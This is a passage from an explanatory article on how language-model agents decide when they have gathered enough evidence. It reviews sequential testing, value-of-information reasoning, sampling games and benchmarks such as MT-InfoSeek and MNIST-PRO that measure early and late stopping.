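With a deduction of 0.02 per bead, drawing those 37 beads takes 0.74 off the score and leaves about 0.22, which is worse than guessing without drawing. The test still needs the fewest beads to reach 95% confidence, but that confidence isn't worth the points lost. An instruction such as "keep searching until you are 95% sure" can therefore make an agent search too much when the available evidence is weak. Thresholds that account for the deduction avoid this.

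Wald's test also handles evidence of unequal strength, because the tester can multiply the ratios of the separate pieces. In the shop example, timeouts in the second service's log were nine times as likely if the database was at fault. Another clue that was twice as likely if the database was at fault would bring the combined ratio to 18. But multiplying is valid only if the clues are independent of each other under each possible cause. Three log lines that record the same failed connection count as one clue, and an agent that treats them as three will become confident too quickly.

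In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to systems that put a yes-or-no question to several language models with different prices, speeds and accuracies. The system updates its belief after each reply and stops once the chance of error is low enough. They prove that when the required confidence is high, a system needs at most two models to come close to the lowest possible cost. One should be especially good at confirming "yes" and the other "no", and the system should query the one that matches the answer that currently seems more likely. In their analysis of weak evidence, the best plan that fixes all the queries in advance costs four times as much as deciding after each reply.

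Their calculation assumes each model's accuracy is known from past data, and it doesn't cover open-ended answers or agents that act on their surroundings. Mehta and Datta found that a model can keep giving the same wrong answer, so repeated replies from the same model may not be independent evidence.

### The value of information

Evidence is worth gathering when it is expected to improve the decision by more than the value of the resources used to gather it. To apply this rule, an agent compares the value of deciding now with the value of its position after the next piece of evidence, averaged over the possible results, minus the value of those resources. The value of each later position must include the option of gathering more evidence. If the number of observations is limited, a tester can calculate these values by starting after the last one, when the agent can only decide, and working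 backward.

Evidence that can't change the decision, now or later, is worth nothing by this rule, but people often want it anyway. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, asked people about a patient who has an 80% chance of globoma, and otherwise has popitis or flapemia. All three diseases are made up, and each has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. An "ET scan" is always positive in popitis, always negative in flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative in globoma. Many people said they would run the scan even if it was expensive and no other test was possible.

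If popitis and flapemia are equally common, then among 100 such patients, 40 with globoma and 10 with popitis will have a positive scan. The other 40 with globoma and the 10 with flapemia will have a negative one. Globoma is 80% likely after either result, so the doctor should treat it regardless. The scan is still informative, since a positive result rules out flapemia and doubles the chance of popitis. An agent that rated evidence by how much it changed the agent's beliefs would therefore order the scan.

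The scan could be useful if another test were possible. Suppose a blood test showed for certain whether a patient had globoma. With the blood test alone, the doctor would treat 90% of patients correctly, because the doctor would still have to guess between the other two diseases for the 20% without globoma. Adding the scan would raise this to 100%, so the scan, like the second bead, is useful in combination even though it is worthless alone.

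*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) credits Radner and Stiglitz (1984) with the observation that a very small amount of information is almost always worth nothing, because it is too weak to change a choice. The value of evidence can therefore stay at zero until there is enough of it to matter. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures an amount of information, and that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout. But each search uses up some of an agent's budget, and when evidence is counted in single beads or searches, the first one can still be worth nothing by itself.

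*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* examines how to find the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. When many options look the same at the start, it is often better to ignore some than to spread the measurements evenly. An agent with ten suspects and ten tests may therefore do better to test a few suspects thoroughly than to test each one once.

Rough probabilities are often good enough to apply the rule. In the shop example, the second log was right 90% of the time, and reading it was worth up to £300. If it were right only 65% of the time, reading it would still be worth up to £50, far more than a few seconds of an agent's time. At 60% or below, it would be worth nothing by itself, because the agent would blame the payment service whatever the log showed, so the tester only needs to know whether the log is right more than 60% of the time.

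### When nobody knows the probabilities

For many tasks, even a rough estimate isn't possible. For example, nobody can say how likely a web page is to contain a particular sentence if a historical claim is false. In these cases, testers need another way to decide how much evidence is enough.

Under the strictest standard, an agent has enough evidence only when the facts it has gathered logically determine the answer. To find the total price of three items, for example, it needs all three prices and nothing else. A program can check this without human judgment, but only in problems with a closed set of rules. The standard also requires certainty, so an agent that stops when it is 97% sure has stopped too early, even if removing the remaining doubt isn't worth the effort. And the standard can be wrong about what the agent needed to look up, because a model may have learned one of the missing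 facts in training.

For open-ended work, a tester can ask an expert annotator to judge which evidence an investigator should have had before deciding. Annotators can consider context that no formula covers, but they may overlook valid routes, as Wang and colleagues' annotators sometimes did. Annotators who already know the answer may also find early clues more conclusive than they were at the time. Having two people annotate the same cases without knowing the outcome would expose some of these errors, and their disagreements would show which cases have no clear stopping point.

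An official finding, such as an accident investigator's report or a court's judgment, draws on more time and expertise than most annotators have. It is a better guide to the right answer than to when there was enough evidence to reach it. Investigators may keep working long after the cause is clear because the law requires it, or close a case because money has run out. Different bodies also require different levels of proof. A criminal court may acquit someone whom a civil court would hold responsible on the same evidence, so an agent that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily misjudged the evidence. If the finding is public, the model may have memorized it during training.

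Testers can also measure success directly by interrupting the agent after each search and making it answer, then repeating this over many tasks. Plotting the success rate against the number of searches shows how much each further search helps. If testers also set a price per search, they can calculate which stopping point is best on average. Xie and colleagues' results for o4-mini are an example. But the curve shows how much evidence is enough for that agent, not what the evidence supports. It may be flat because the agent reasons poorly, as Gogleva and colleagues' agents did, or high because some answers were lucky guesses.

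A tester can also fall into the one-step trap when reading a measured curve. A person who had to answer after exactly one, two, three, four or five beads from the 85:15 jars would be right 85%, 85%, 94%, 94% and 97% of the time. A tester who assumed that evidence stopped helping at the first flat stretch would conclude that one bead was enough, so the curve has to extend well past that stretch. The curve also understates what a flexible rule can do, since stopping when one colour leads by two beads gives 97% accuracy with fewer than three beads on average.

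Applying two of these standards to the same tasks is useful because they fail in different ways. If the success rate keeps rising after an agent has every fact on the annotators' list, the list is probably missing something. If the success rate is already high before the agent has those facts, the list may be too strict, or the model may be guessing well or remembering the answer. Reading the trajectories, and removing evidence to see whether the answer changes, can help distinguish these explanations.

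## Giving language models sampling games

In a small game with known odds, a tester can calculate the best moment to stop for any run of results. Agents lose points for stopping too early or too late, and the tester can see which mistake each one made. Testers can also repeat a game thousands of times, which would be impractical for most real investigations.

The beads task is the obvious game to use, but nobody appears to have published a test of language models on its draws-to-decision version. In the closest studies, the model doesn't choose when to stop drawing. In an urn task from *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for models, the model learns the colour of a single ball and estimates which of two urns it came from. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), ChatGPT receives the results of a fixed number of draws from one of two bingo cages and has to say which cage it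 was. These tasks can show whether a model weighs evidence correctly, but not whether it would have asked for more before answering.

An early study, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), tested how models explore in Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The game has no final answer to commit to, and newer models have since replaced those tested. But the study raised the question of whether more reasoning makes a model better at gathering evidence, which a later study tested directly.

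### Choosing evidence with four buttons

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a game with four buttons. (They presented an earlier version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*.) Each press of a button shows red or green. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. A right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100, and the number of presses doesn't affect the score. In each round, up to three randomly chosen buttons are unavailable, so players can't always press the one they want.

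The best strategy is to always press the available button that seems most likely to be the biased one. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being biased. A red result raises the pressed button's chance to 37.5%, and a green result lowers it to about 6%, which nearly rules that button out. A player who follows this strategy and then names the most likely button wins 67.8% of games on average. No strategy can do better, because the shorter games don't supply enough evidence.

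Fifty people played in a one-hour live competition, and 46 finished all 100 games. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by how much they could reason before each choice. Base models had to reply with a single token, which is a word or part of a word. A second group wrote up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The third group consisted of reasoning models, most of which played at both low and high effort. Every model played at least 1,400 games in each condition.

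A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. To separate these, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence from each player's presses. The gap between that figure and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between it and the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor inference.

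People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. At high effort, the reasoning models lost 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference, so they won about as often as people did, but most of their loss came from sampling. Raising the effort from low to high cut the loss from inference by 10.9 points on average and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

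Thinking too little about which button to press doesn't seem to be the explanation. At high effort, the small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision, yet the extra reasoning helped the final decision more. In the most striking case, GPT-5 at low effort pressed a button that had about a 25% chance of being the biased one, given the results so far, which is no better than pressing at random. At high effort that figure rose to 61% by the end of the longest games, while the button it finally named was 80% likely to be right.

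Some of the weaker models also kept relying on early evidence after later results pointed elsewhere. In one game, the results favoured button C at first, then button A from around the 11th round. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) moved from a pattern associated with C to one associated with A within a few rounds. At low effort, they stayed near the C pattern until the end. This is a single game, but it shows how a model can settle on an answer while still collecting evidence.

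The game fixes the number of rounds and tells the player in advance, so it mainly tests which evidence a model chooses rather than when the model stops. It also uses only one set of odds. A tester could turn it into a stopping test by charging for each press and letting the player answer at any time. The best policy would be harder to compute, but a program could still find it by working backward.

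### Paying for information

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game that does let the player decide when to stop gathering evidence. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes and knows how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket contains. In most versions, the player loses 2 points for each of these numbers they reveal. They can choose a basket at any time and earn the value of its contents. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

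Two of the eight models made opposite mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing any numbers. GPT-4o Mini often revealed numbers in multiples of five, apparently uncovering whole rows or columns, and lost many points by doing so. They earned about 147 and 143 points, no better than chance, and the scores alone don't show that they played differently. People earned about 161 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each earned about 163. These models are now old, but a tester who records only the score would miss the same difference between newer ones.

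Cherep and colleagues built the game to study nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. In one version, an opening message recommended a basket picked at random and revealed its highest number for free. People chose that basket 37% of the time, and the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time. A hint in the prompt can therefore determine which answer a model commits to, so a test of when models stop gathering evidence needs wording that doesn't favour any answer.

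A poor result in a game like this can mean that the model is bad at weighing price against evidence, or just that it doesn't know the odds. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this by giving a model the odds explicitly. Their simplest setting has three closed boxes, one of which contains a prize. The player can commit to a box or first check one, and each check multiplies the eventual prize by a fraction such as 0.8. The small model Qwen3-8B played 100 games in each condition:

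| Told each box's probability | Reasoned before acting | Games matching the stated best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.44 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.48 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.44 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.63 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about the model's judgement, because nobody could reliably follow the best policy without knowing the probabilities. The last two rows are a fairer test. The model had the same information in both but used it well only when it could reason first.

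The policy in the table, which Ding and colleagues describe as the best, is to commit when a box's probability is higher than the multiplier and otherwise to check the most likely box. This is right for two boxes, but with three it sometimes recommends a check that lowers the expected prize. Suppose the three boxes are equally likely and each check multiplies the prize by 0.4. Under this policy the player checks a box, because 1/3 is less than 0.4. But guessing at once earns 0.33 on average, while checking one box and then guessing, if necessary, earns 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 0.27, and a second check would only lower this. The model's rewards don't depend on the policy, so the benefit of knowing the odds still holds. But a tester should have a program work out the best policy in full, even for a game this small.

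The other two settings are closer to real work. In the second, the model answers factual questions and can run one search first, which multiplies its reward by a number between 0.1 and 0.65. It should search if its chance of being right after searching, times the multiplier, is higher than its chance of being right without searching. Qwen3-8B was right 23% of the time when it never searched and 58% of the time when it always did, so for a typical question, searching raises the expected reward if the multiplier is above about 0.39. Without reasoning, the model searched for 98% of the questions, regardless of the multiplier. With reasoning, it searched for 61%, but the multiplier still had only a weak effect on whether it searched.

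In the third setting, an agent has to write code that reads a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can run a test that reveals one feature of the format, such as the character that separates the columns, or it can run code based on a guess. Tests and attempts both carry a penalty. The prompted agent always ran a test before its first attempt, even when the penalty for an attempt was smaller than the penalty for a test. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included these penalties raised the agent's average reward, but the trained agent still tested first every time.

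Tasks like these don't come with known probabilities, so the researchers estimated them. For the questions, they asked the model how confident it was and corrected that confidence using its past accuracy, because the raw figure was off by about 62 percentage points on average. For the files, a small separate model predicted the format from the file's name. With these estimates in the prompt, the question-answering agent searched less when the penalty for searching was higher, and the coding agent began to guess first when the penalty for guessing was low.

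### Stopping with part of the picture hidden

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *MNIST-PRO*, tested ten recent models on handwritten digits hidden behind a mask. The agent sees the digit through a square window that covers about a twelfth of the picture. It moves the window one step at a time and names the digit when it is ready. It has up to 36 steps, enough to see the whole picture, and there is no charge for using them. Six of the models show how differently agents can fail:

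| Model | Average steps | Correct | Correct when shown the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 2.8 | 13% | 91% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 4.6 | 29% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.7 | 37% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 8.2 | 75% | 98% |
| Claude-5-Fable | 10.5 | 50% | 95% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 16.0 | 23% | 94% |

The first three committed early. In a similar version of the task, GLM-4.6V had seen only 37% of the digit's strokes on average when it answered. Claude-5-Sonnet looked the longest but was still usually wrong.

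Early stopping was easiest to see when the picture contained two digits side by side. In 323 of 1,600 such runs, the agent named only one digit, and in 238 of those 323 it had not seen any part of the other. Agents often mistook the blank space after the first digit for the end of the picture and answered after about 15 of the 78 steps they were allowed.

To find out how much of the failure came from stopping too early, the researchers pasted the glimpses from each run in their proper places on a single picture and showed it to the same model. On two-digit pictures, this raised Claude-5-Opus's accuracy from 13% to 67% and Claude-5-Fable's from 18% to 69%, so these agents had often seen enough but failed to combine what they saw. Pasting the glimpses together didn't help when the agent had never looked at one of the digits. When Gemini-3.7-Flash read pictures assembled from one set of GPT-5.6-Sol's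 runs, it was right 87% of the time if both digits appeared and never if one was missing.

More reasoning did lengthen the search here. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6-Sol took 35 steps on two-digit pictures instead of 17, and its accuracy rose from 1% to 29%. Guiomar and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect because their game fixed the number of rounds. However, this result comes from only one model, and the improvement was much smaller when the model had to rely on written notes instead of its earlier glimpses.

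MNIST-PRO is a weaker test of stopping than a game with known odds. Nobody has calculated how likely a digit is to be a 7 once an agent has seen a particular stroke, so there is no known best stopping point to compare the agent's with. There is also no penalty for continuing to look long after the digit is obvious.

### A beads task for language models

A beads task for models would fill this gap if it avoided the flaws of the human version. The first danger is that a model trained on descriptions of the task may recognise it and imitate a careful person. So and Kwok print both of their 20-bead sequences in full, and the clinical web page *Jumping to conclusions* gives a script to follow after each bead. Changing the beads to fish isn't enough, because *Psychotic Experiences and Overhasty Inferences Are Related to Maladaptive Learning* describes a version with carp and trout from two lakes.

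The tester should therefore write several new cover stories. In one, two machines might stamp tiles with a star or a ring, one making mostly stars and the other mostly rings. The model receives tiles from one machine without being told which, and can ask for another tile or name the machine. Giving the model the traditional jar task as well would show how much recognizing the task affects its behavior.

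For each game, a program should choose the machine at random and generate every tile independently at the stated odds, instead of following a fixed sequence as the human task usually does. Every model should play the same random sequences, so that none gets an easier set.

The game also needs several odds and several prices. Suppose a right answer earns 200 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The formula for the best lead then gives:

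| Odds | Best lead at 1 point per tile | At 4 points | At 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 75:25 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 60:40 | 6 | 2 | 0 (guess at once) |

Using only one penalty per tile could be misleading. At 6 points per tile, a lead of two is best for all three odds, so a model that always stopped at a lead of two, regardless of the odds, would get a perfect score. Any limit on the number of tiles should also be generous, perhaps 200, because a model close to the limit should accept a smaller lead. Reaching a lead of six at 60:40 takes about 25 tiles on average and sometimes many more.

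The tester should state the penalty per tile, in points, in half of the games and leave it out of the other half. Without a stated penalty there is no best lead at which to stop, but the lead at which the model does stop implies a range of penalties. For example, waiting for a lead of exactly four at 75:25 makes sense only if the penalty is between about 0.8 and 2.1 points per tile. The tester can work out this range for each set of odds. If the ranges don't overlap, the model isn't weighing the evidence against any consistent penalty.

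Before scoring anything, the tester should check that the model has understood the rules. In a separate copy of the conversation, the tester can ask what a tile costs, what a right answer earns and which machine makes more stars. The tester can also check understanding with a few games with odds of 100:0, as Baker and colleagues did in their experiment. The prompt should not recommend an option or mark one as the default, and it should vary whether it mentions asking or answering first. The tester should also publish the full prompt and the model's settings, since Klevjer and Pfuhl point out that human studies often omit such details.

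Asking the model how sure it is after each tile is useful, but it can change what the model does next. The script on the clinical web page has people rate their confidence before they decide whether to continue, which may make them notice a doubt they would otherwise have ignored. With a model, the tester can avoid this by copying the conversation after each tile, asking for a probability in the copy, and then continuing the original game without the question.

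These probabilities help distinguish two causes of early stopping. After two stars and no rings at 75:25, the mostly-star machine is 90% likely. If the model puts it at 99% and stops, it has overrated the evidence. A model that says 90% but stops when the price justifies waiting for a lead of three has judged the evidence correctly but set too low a standard for stopping. The stated probability may not be what drove the model's choice, though, so this comparison can't prove which cause was at work.

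Each combination of odds and price needs many games. With a hundred observations of the model at the same lead, a tester can estimate how often it stops there to within about ten percentage points. With fewer, they could easily mistake random stopping for a rule. A model that stops at a lead of two in half of its games and continues in the rest doesn't have a fixed standard, even if its average looks sensible.

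The basic score for a game is the lead at which the model stopped minus the best lead. A negative score means the model stopped too early, and a positive score means it stopped too late. The tester should report the two separately, because they would cancel out in an average. The score misses over-searching when a model passes the best lead, keeps asking for tiles, then falls back to the best lead and stops there with a score of zero. The tester can catch this by counting the tiles the model took after first reaching the best lead.

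Evaluators should report this score together with the points a model loses compared with the best rule. A model that always answered after one tile would lose about 40 points per game at 60:40 when each tile deducts 1 point. One that always waited for a lead of three would lose about 62 points per game at 90:10 when each tile deducts 30.

### Whether behaviour in a game carries over to real work

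The main objection to these games is that they may not predict what an agent does at work. A game gives the agent the possible answers and the odds, and its evidence comes in equal pieces at a fixed price. The agent in the shop, by contrast, had to think of the database as a possible cause before it could judge how likely that was.

The studies above partly support the objection. When Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the exact probabilities in the box game, its average reward rose by 31%. Estimated probabilities raised its reward by less than 4% on the factual questions and by about 5% on the data files. The model could weigh odds against penalties almost perfectly when the odds were exact, but better weighing raised its reward much less in the realistic tasks, where the odds were estimates.

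When a model stops searching also depends on the program around it. Without tools for writing and running code, Gemini-3.7-Flash stopped too early on two-digit pictures, taking 28 steps and getting 47% right. With those tools, it took 41 steps and got 63% right. Toh and colleagues then let it keep notes from one picture to the next and told it whether its answers were right. It took 64 steps, but the extra searching didn't improve its accuracy, which stayed at 63%.

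A model's behaviour can change even between versions of the same game. When players lost 2 points for each number they revealed, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o both revealed numbers roughly as people did. In a version where players lost 3 points per number, Claude 3 Haiku revealed very few numbers and GPT-4o revealed many.

Familiarity may also affect when a model stops gathering evidence. Toh and colleagues report that agents tended to search exhaustively instead of stopping early in ScrambleToolBench, a test where the tools' names don't reveal what they do. They suggest that models stop early on digits because a familiar stroke makes them confident too soon. If so, a beads task with an unfamiliar cover story could make a model look more patient than it would be with an ordinary server log. This is another reason to use several cover stories, including some mundane ones.

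None of these studies compares when the same models stop in a game and in real work. A tester could run a dozen or more models through both the beads task and a set of realistic investigations, such as the fault diagnoses of Wang and colleagues. If the models that stop at too small a lead in the game also leave investigations incomplete, the game can serve as a quick early warning. Without that comparison, a bad result in the game is more informative than a good one. A model that stops at the wrong lead despite understanding the rules and knowing the odds and the price of each draw has failed at the simplest form of the decision, but a model that stops at the right lead may still fail when it has to estimate the odds itself.

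## Testing with problems whose missing facts are known

A sampling game requires known odds, which few real problems have. Testers can instead take a problem with a definite answer, hide some of the facts needed to solve it, and let the model ask for them. After each reply, a program can check whether the facts the model has leave only one possible answer, which is the strictest standard of sufficient evidence. The model has stopped too early if it answers before meeting that standard, and too late if it asks another question after meeting it.

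### Two earlier tests

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into consultations. The model gets a patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question such as which treatment is best. Before choosing, it can question a simulated patient, a second language model that replies with facts from the patient's record. The models of the time asked no questions in most cases. Their accuracy was about 11% lower when they could ask questions than when they had to answer at once, partly because they repeated questions and asked for things that weren't in the record.

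MediQ mainly scores the final answer, which a model can often get right without asking anything. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B chose the right option 46% of the time with no information about the patient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer model, Qwen3-30B, giving it only the opening information and not letting it ask questions. It still got 58% to 69% right, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it saw the full record. A model that scores 65% on MediQ may therefore have learned nothing from its questions.

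*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) scored the model's choice of question instead of its answer. Each problem lacks one necessary fact, and the model picks from a list the question that would supply it. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, the model needs to ask how many she had at the start. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question for 98% of maths problems written as equations, but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. Inability to solve the puzzles doesn't explain the logic failures, because a model's score for choosing questions barely changed when the researchers kept only the puzzles it could solve once it had the missing fact.

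Those models are now old. QuestBench also barely tests whether a model knows when to stop asking questions, because each problem needs only one good question. When a problem lacks several facts, the model has to decide after each reply whether to ask again.

### How MT-InfoSeek works

Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek to test this decision. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, the model reads rules about someone called Alice, such as that she is adorable if she is calm, light and talkative. The model has to find out whether she has one trait by asking about others. In the biology problems, the rules describe how genes switch each other on and off, and the model asks about their starting states to predict which state the network will settle into. The medical problems come from textbook decision trees, and the general-knowledge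 ones are games of Twenty Questions.

An example on Huang and colleagues' project page starts with a 35-year-old who has pain in an upper limb. The model learns that the pain is worst in the hand, that the fingers don't change colour in the cold, and that a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends. It then diagnoses trigger finger.

To know when a model has asked enough, the researchers work out each problem's minimal sufficient set. This is the smallest set of hidden facts that settles the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. Its size, k, is the number of facts the problem lacks. Their illustration is an animal that can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask about three traits (some sharks lay eggs, so the table counts them as egg-layers):

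| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Facts that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Yes | No | Gills |
| Dolphin | No | No | No | Eggs |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | Feathers |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No | All three |

No two of these questions are always enough. Without the feathers question, a turtle looks the same as a penguin; without the eggs question, it looks the same as a dolphin; and without the gills question, it looks the same as a shark. The minimal sufficient set therefore has three facts, and k is 3. Feathers alone identify the penguin, although the paper says it is the animal that takes all three questions.

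A model that asks only about gills has therefore learned enough if the animal is a shark, but too little if it is a turtle.

The researchers run a problem once for each possible answer, with the same opening facts each time, so that a model can't do well by always guessing "shark". Each logic problem appears twice, once with the trait true and once with it false, so a model that makes the same guess both times gets only one right. This produces 9,006 tasks from the 5,251 problems. The maths problems have only one task each, but a number is harder to guess than a yes or no.

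A model could also get lucky with its questions. In the logic and biology problems, a program therefore picks the reply that leaves the most answers possible while staying consistent with the hidden answer. When the researchers reran the biology problems with more helpful replies, scores were higher but still fell as k increased.

The main measure is final sufficiency, the share of tasks in which the facts the model had when it stopped asking left only one possible answer. Because this doesn't depend on the model's answer, it distinguishes bad reasoning, where the model has enough facts but answers wrongly, from stopping too early, where it lacks enough facts even if it guesses correctly.

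### How often models stop too early

The table shows six of the models' results on the logic problems. The prompt told them that the opening facts were insufficient and that they should ask questions before answering, but as few as possible.

| Model | Enough facts, k = 1 | Enough facts, k = 2 | Enough facts, k = 3 | Correct answers, k = 3 | Asked more after having enough, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
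| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 97% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 98% | 94% | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 91% | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 84% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 60% | 41% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71% | 49% | 28% | 62% | 23% |

Every model gathered enough facts less often as k rose. The researchers stopped each run after ten questions, but raising the limit to 20 for a few representative models made no significant difference. Weak reasoning did not cause the decline either. Qwen3-30B answered 98% of the k = 3 problems correctly when it was given all the missing facts, but it gathered enough facts on its own in only 28% of them.

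Accuracy scores miss much of this because a model can guess correctly without enough facts. Gemini 3 Flash answered 68% of the k = 3 tasks correctly but had enough facts in only 41%, so at least 27% of its answers were right by luck. In an extreme case, a biology task, the model predicts whether one gene ends up on or off. With four facts missing, Qwen3.5-35B asked fewer than one question on average and never had enough facts, but it was still right 49% of the time.

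The last column shows the opposite error. GPT-5 had enough facts in 96% of the k = 3 tasks but kept asking afterwards in 82%, so it stopped as soon as it had enough in only about 14%. Gemini 3 Flash also stopped at the right point in about 14% of tasks. GPT-5 usually stopped too late and Gemini 3 Flash usually stopped too early, but only stopping too early lowers the final sufficiency score. Most of the on-or-off gene tasks had no more than ten genes to ask about, so a model that asked about every gene would have had a perfect score.

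The same model can make different errors in different domains. On the harder maths set, GPT-5-mini always gathered enough facts and almost never asked for more. On the k = 3 logic problems, it usually asked too many questions. On the on-or-off gene tasks with four facts missing, it stopped too early two-thirds of the time. Testing it in only one of these domains would have made it seem well judged, overcautious or hasty, depending on the domain.

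Newer models still ask too little when a task depends on facts they have to get from people. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares the plans models make after asking their own questions with those they make when given every hidden fact. The plans' loss scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 when models had all the facts and from 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask. In 58% of the tasks where it had to ask, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an initial plan that couldn't be carried out.

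A model that asks for the right information can still give the wrong answer. In *MIRA-Math* (2026), where models request missing facts for maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at requesting the right fact but gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.1. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished record of questions and replies from Twenty Questions, stronger models identified the hidden object more often.

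### Whether models know what they lack

A model might stop early because it fails to detect that facts are missing. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave models the logic problems and asked how many more facts they needed, from none to four. The models answered "none" for fewer than 1% of the problems, so they almost always detected that something was missing, but they often got the number wrong. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three.

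When two facts were missing, models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. This case gives the fairest comparison because the options included two numbers below the correct one and two above it. The models gave these estimates before asking any questions. The low estimates are consistent with the models stopping early, but don't prove that underestimating caused them to stop.

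Telling models k helped only a little. In a separate test, models had to list all the facts they would need before receiving any replies. Gemini 3 Flash named exactly the right two facts in 22% of the k = 2 problems, and in 35% when it was told there were two. For GPT-5 on the k = 3 problems, being told the number made almost no difference (18% without it and 17% with it). The main difficulty is choosing which questions to ask, and a prompt that gives only their number doesn't remove it.

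A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, the researchers compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that gathered enough facts differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. When one fact was missing, models whose early questions were useful tended to do best. When three were missing, useful early questions were no longer linked to better results, and models that asked more questions tended to do best.

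The order of questions matters in the medical problems, where one finding determines which to look for next. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination the patient needs. When GPT-5-mini obtained all three hidden findings, it chose the right recommendation 82% of the time if it asked in the textbook's order and 62% of the time if it didn't.

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy. But the model had the same findings in both cases, so a wrong order may be a sign that the model didn't know the procedure. When they put all 59 decision trees in the prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 98% after asking in the right order and 93% after asking in the wrong one. The smaller gap fits this explanation, although the model asked in the wrong order in only 15 runs.

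### Rejecting early answers

If a model stops too early, making it continue might fix the problem. Huang and colleagues tested this on logic problems with three missing facts. Whenever a model tried to answer before it had asked three questions, they rejected the answer and told it to ask another question. The model still chose its own questions and could stop any time after the third, whether or not it had learned enough.

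| Model | Enough facts, normally | Enough facts, early answers rejected | Average questions, normally | Average questions, early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 28% | 53% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 66% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high effort) | 82% | 83% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 89% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B could evidently find more of the facts than it normally did, so some of its failures came from stopping early. But it still fell short in 47% of the tasks, which shows that requiring a minimum number of questions doesn't ensure that the questions are useful.

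Huang and colleagues are cautious about this result because a rejection tells the model that it knows too little, which the model would otherwise have to work out for itself. The Qwen models also asked more extra questions than the minimum required, perhaps because the rejection made them more careful. The researchers therefore see the result as evidence of what the models can do when corrected, not of how well they judge when to stop. A tester could check how much the rejection matters by also rejecting some answers from models that already have enough facts. If those models ask as many extra questions as models that lack facts, they are responding to the rejection and not to a gap in what they know.

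The warning in the original prompt has a similar effect. Removing it lowered the share of logic problems in which Qwen3-4B gathered enough facts by 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share for GPT-5-mini. Users rarely point out that their own requests are incomplete, so the results with the warning probably overstate how well the weaker models would do in practice.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a related experiment with agents that turn requests into database queries. On their own, the agents often submitted a query while parts of the request were still unclear. Instructing them to first ask a set number of questions recovered much of the lost performance. When they were told to ask two, most of their questions were about real ambiguities, but the paper warns against simply maximising the number. An instruction given in advance doesn't show an agent that a particular answer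 was premature, though it still tells the agent to ask.

### What these tests leave out

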